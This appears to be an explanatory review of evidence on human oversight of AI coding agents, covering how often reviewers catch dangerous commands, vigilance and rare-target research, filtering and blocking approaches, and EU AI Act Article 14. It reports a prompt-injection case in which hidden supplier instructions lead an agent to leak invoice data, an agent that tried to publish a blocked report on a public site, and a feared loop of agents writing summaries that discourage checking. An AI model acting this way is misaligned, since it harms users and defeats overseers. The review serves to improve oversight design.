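The testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check stopped about the same share throughout.

But people were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early on. If all the testers had stopped 17%, they would have caught 179 commands, 36 more than they did. They missed 910, so the decline during the session accounts for only about 4% of the misses.

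Tiredness from answering prompts can't explain much of the early failure, because these testers had answered few of them. Habituation could explain it if they had learned to click through similar prompts in earlier jobs. They may also have failed to understand the command, assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, or concentrated on the coding task they thought they were there to do. Anthropic's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

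The decline may not mean that individual testers got worse. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. If some testers read every prompt and others clicked through at once, the fast clickers would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. If they also made up more of the late group, the catch rate would fall even if nobody's attention had changed. The check's steady performance makes it less likely that the late commands were harder to recognise.

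If the decline is real, it could come from fatigue, habituation or a long run of harmless requests. Giving some testers a break halfway through would have helped to distinguish these causes.

The setting also limits how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and several developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they paid less attention in controlled environments. People might be more careful on a company's live database, but less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the automated check the default. However, the difference between 143 and 937 is too large for small flaws in the method to explain.

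### When people catch more

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

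Several differences could explain this. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and participants spent only about two and a half minutes on their decisions. Some of the seven unwanted actions were also matters of taste. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and the group blocked about 68% of the other six.

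Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. Another 44 participants answered only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions, and they blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group of 35 wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the rule-writers never saw prompts for actions they had already banned. Even 18 prompts are too few to tire most people, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer's daily prompts fell from 200 to 100.

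Performance can improve during a session. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. By the second round they had more practice, and they had also seen how their first-round solutions had done, which may have made them more careful.

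As in Anthropic's study, a long session can't explain most of the failures, because participants missed 72% of the defects in the first round. They also seldom knew they were missing anything. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions in which the defect remained.

Any extra care after a mistake may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result needs to be replicated.

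### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, which holds a business's live data.

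Actions the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm at that level or above in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so comparing the two modes also requires knowing how many sessions the safety system flags in each. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%) would be harmful, so auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the flagging rates.

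Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have had different skills and tasks. Anthropic does not say whether a person had approved each harmful action in the manual sessions. Some of these actions may have run without a prompt, because so many allow-rules were in use. The comparison is consistent with the 1,053-person study, but on its own it is weak evidence that the check prevents harm.

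### Twice as much code to review

Developers also approve each other's finished work. A developer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had called for the number of merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

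The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the way they reviewed changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
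| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed amount of time than exhaustion, because reviewers kept doing the same amount of detailed work, but on a smaller share of the code. An approval without comment doesn't prove inattention, since the reviewer may have read the changes and found nothing wrong.

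The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and his colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the measure misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Less careful review could also keep the share low, because unnoticed mistakes don't get reversed. And automated reviewers were covering far more of the code, so the steady share doesn't show that human review had been unnecessary.

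Code review seems to be getting less thorough too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024. They fell on pull requests with and without signs of AI use, so the decline isn't only a response to AI-written code, though some AI use may have left no trace. People also reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. He et al. found no such gap when they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

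Many reviewers now use AI to keep up with the volume of work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) examined whether reviewers who use AI have less trouble with that volume, and its results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. The people under the most pressure may be the most likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the benefit.

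### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users may supervise agents differently rather than less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

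Interruptions could rise without any increase in attention, because people who see a prompt before each step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since many others will have stopped using the tool before then.

Independent data give the idea limited support. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%, but the interruption rate stayed about the same. If handing over more work led people to interrupt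 more, the rate should have risen. This isn't a direct test, though, because the study followed the whole group over time, not individual users as they gained experience.

These developers still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Their objections seem to be mostly about the quality of the work. In Anthropic's study, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose a poor approach or changed more than they had requested.

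Many users would rather give feedback at these points than approve every command. Among 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 2 preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Stepping in later works well for a bad design, which the developer can throw away, but less well for a dangerous command. The median turn in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected lasted about 20 seconds, and a command that deletes a database or publishes a password can finish before the user notices it.

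## Designing human oversight for limited attention

When a command can do damage in a few seconds, somebody has to check it before it runs. People had trouble with this kind of checking long before AI agents existed, and psychologists have studied why since the Second World War.

### Watching for something that seldom happens

British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay had to watch a radar screen for hours, looking for blips that might be German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

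In Mackworth's "Clock Test", published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved in steps and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments found that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or an update on how the person was doing. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025).

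Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. If $H$ is the share of real signals that a person reports and $F$ is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, $c$, measures how reluctant the person is to report one. Suppose an observer reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals, so that $d'$ is about 2 and $c$ is 0. If $c$ rises to 1, the observer reports only 50% of signals and 2% of non-signals, although $d'$ hasn't changed.

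Of two studies published in 1963, one found a higher criterion and the other found lower sensitivity. Critics later pointed out that when people make almost no false reports to begin with, that number has little room to fall, so a change of criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large experiment with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no longer found evidence of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate at once, in different proportions for different tasks.

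### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect of rare targets differs from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long somebody has been watching. Rarity can matter even in a short session, and a rest doesn't make targets more common.

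People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The average effect is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

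People may miss very rare targets even more often. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These were different items, so some of the gap may come from differences in how easy they were to see.

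### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect the first case a person sees, even when errors are common. Experimenters can detect it by showing people the same case with and without the machine's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Some may have trusted the car, while others may not have been watching.

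Permission prompts can lead people to miss dangerous actions in three ways. The agent has already proposed the action, which invites automation bias. Most proposals are harmless, so people rarely see a dangerous one. The prompts may also continue all day, which can cause a vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over time. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so rarity and automation bias are likelier explanations for their misses than the vigilance decrement.

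### Sending people fewer requests

The simplest remedy is to have software approve routine requests and send only the risky ones to a person. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, two of them harmful. A reviewer who sees all 200 and catches 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, stops 0.1 harmful requests on average. Suppose instead that a filter sends the reviewer 20 requests, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 17% of those, as the testers did early on. The reviewer then stops $2 \times 0.90 \times 0.17 \approx 0.31$ harmful requests on average.

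| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests among them | Catch rate | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.2 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 20 chosen by the filter, reviewer no more alert | 1.8 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 20 chosen by the filter, reviewer more alert | 1.8 | 17% | 0.31 |

The filter helps only if it finds the harmful requests and the reviewer also becomes more alert. Cutting prompts at random does more harm than good, because most of the dangerous requests run without review. If a tired reviewer catches 5% of the harmful requests they see and an alert one catches 17%, the filter has to send the alert reviewer at least 29% of all harmful requests ($0.05/0.17$) to match a tired reviewer who sees everything.

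The example's assumptions favor the filter. A reviewer facing 200 requests would be fresh for some of them. If the catch rate were 17% for the first 50 and 5% for the rest, it would average 8%, and without a filter the reviewer would stop 0.16 harmful requests. The example also assumes that the requests the filter passes on are no harder to judge than the average harmful one. The two catch rates come from different people, so they may not show what one person would gain from seeing fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment with simulated errands, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter.

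*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important, and the best policy depended on how quickly the simulated reviewer tired.

Even in the best row of the table, about 1.7 of the two harmful requests get through: 0.2 never reach the reviewer, and the reviewer approves about 1.5. If the filter blocked all 20 requests it now sends to the reviewer, it would stop 1.8 harmful ones but also about 18 harmless ones. Compared with blocking all 20, the reviewer mainly lets the harmless requests through, along with most of the harmful ones.

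### Showing what the action will do

Even alert reviewers can fail to recognise harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the reviewer can't tell from it that the file contains the raw rows.

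Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
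| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may have helped too, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. With each of these prompts, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests when the harm depended on several earlier steps. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes and harmful requests were common, so people would probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

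The better prompts took about twice as long to judge as the short description, and people found them more demanding. A filter could help by showing people fewer prompts. Reading 200 short prompts at 16.3 seconds each takes 54 minutes, while reading 20 full ones at 33.2 seconds each takes 11. But monitoring software has to supply the sentence about the combined effect, and in a separate test the researchers' monitor missed about 11% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on that sentence may never see the violations the monitor missed.

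### Reviewing the plan or the finished work

A person can also approve a whole plan once instead of each step. A plan is easier to understand than a line of shell code, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

However, a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. In the invoice example, the user would have approved a plan to send the auditor the totals, but the hidden instructions later changed what the agent did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Plan review therefore needs software that compares each later action with the plan.

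Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. People can judge related actions together. They also avoid constant interruptions, as Simon's teachers did when they could invite questions. Because the review happens after the agent acts, it can't recall an email or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

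*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of reducing approval fatigue. Automatic approval inside a sandbox, for example, is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly. In May 2026 the paper described screening by risk as the only approach said to combine low fatigue with high security, and reported that no product used it. Three months later, Anthropic made a very similar approach the default in Claude Code.

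### Planting errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. This raised detection on the ordinary displays with no significant increase in false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

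When people had to look for both a T and an O, and the researchers planted only one of them, people got no better at finding the other. Their eye movements suggest this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the tests. A company that planted only commands to delete databases might therefore not help its reviewers notice commands that leak passwords.

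Showing people their results can also backfire. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who got feedback after every trial became even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because the feedback kept confirming that no target was there. Becker and colleagues think their planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the effect. A reviewer should probably hear about missed test items, but not get confirmation after every harmless request.

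Planted errors are the only remedy that measures the catch rate, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If a reviewer stops 10 of 20 planted commands, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, that employers could use the scores to judge staff, and that people may learn to do well on the tests instead of the job.

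### Breaks and written reasons

The vigilance experiments support short shifts. In one early study that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But a break can at best return reviewers to their starting standard. In the example with 200 requests, breaks that kept the catch rate at 17% throughout would stop 0.34 harmful requests and let 1.66 through. That is slightly more than the filter stops, but it would require ten times as many reviews. When reviewers change, the next person also has to work out what the agent has been doing.

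Requiring a reason before approval is meant to make people think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or having them record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Recording a decision first directly addresses automation bias, because reviewers don't yet have a recommendation to accept.

The support for these ideas comes mainly from research on decision aids, and it's unclear how well they would work for permission prompts. Making people wait before answering isn't enough, because it did not eliminate the effect of rarity in earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues review. People may also dislike systems that make them think. Writing 200 reasons at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and many reviewers would soon be pasting the same sentence. Written reasons make more sense for a handful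 of serious decisions.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Software can block some actions outright. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block any action that it judged harmful or couldn't assess, the share of test runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Anthropic's automated check never approves "hard denies", such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

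An agent may look for a way around a block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check stopped it. The safest limits therefore restrict the agent's account, so that they hold whatever method the agent tries. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued in November 2026 that an agent should never have more permissions than the person operating it, and should often have far fewer (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*).

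Blocking also has drawbacks. Somebody has to predict which actions are dangerous, and the same command can be harmless in a test folder and disastrous on a live system. Automated checks also miss some dangerous actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the check blocks an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, who then has to judge some of the hardest cases.

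### The argument over approval

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim about how approving affects people: "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", where she argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. This loss of skill happens more slowly than a lapse in concentration during a shift, and a break won't reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

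The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. This follows from how such training works, but the paper presents it as a risk, not an observed effect. Its evidence on agents consists largely of self-reports and early studies, and the better-established findings come from older kinds of automation. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine only returns results to read, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions.

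Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human overseers and give them better conditions, whereas Amazon's Eric Brandwine wants to use them less often. In a 2026 interview with The Register, reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He compares repeated approvals to hospital alarms, which staff rush to answer at first but stop responding to after enough false ones. Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity, limits its permissions and logs what it does and for whom. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* describes this as "accountability end to end".

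Amazon still uses sign-off, however. In March 2026, after a series of outages, it required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The two positions are compatible because a senior engineer approves a finished change rather than each command that produced it. But if AI keeps increasing the number of changes, those engineers could end up in the situation Brandwine describes.

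*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action in a long task. It recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and that the requirements be relaxed for agents that prove reliable. This saves effort where errors are least likely, but the research on rare targets suggests that as an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain.

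The best argument for human sign-off may be accountability rather than catching errors. A named person who must approve a decision can explain it, answer for it or refuse it. Logs can record who started an agent and what it was allowed to do, but they don't make anyone consider whether the action is right. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that sign-off provides this benefit only if reviewers have the time and authority to question what they see. Otherwise, the person who clicked "approve" may take the blame for a system that nobody could have supervised properly, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

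### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it runs commands. Overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since Mackworth found that urging people to concentrate didn't improve their performance.

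For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The evidence for double-checking is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

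Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, or expressly require anyone to measure that share. A regulator could ask for such evidence because the article requires that people can "effectively" oversee these systems. But a provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias without finding out how many errors its overseers notice. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly, which would measure this.
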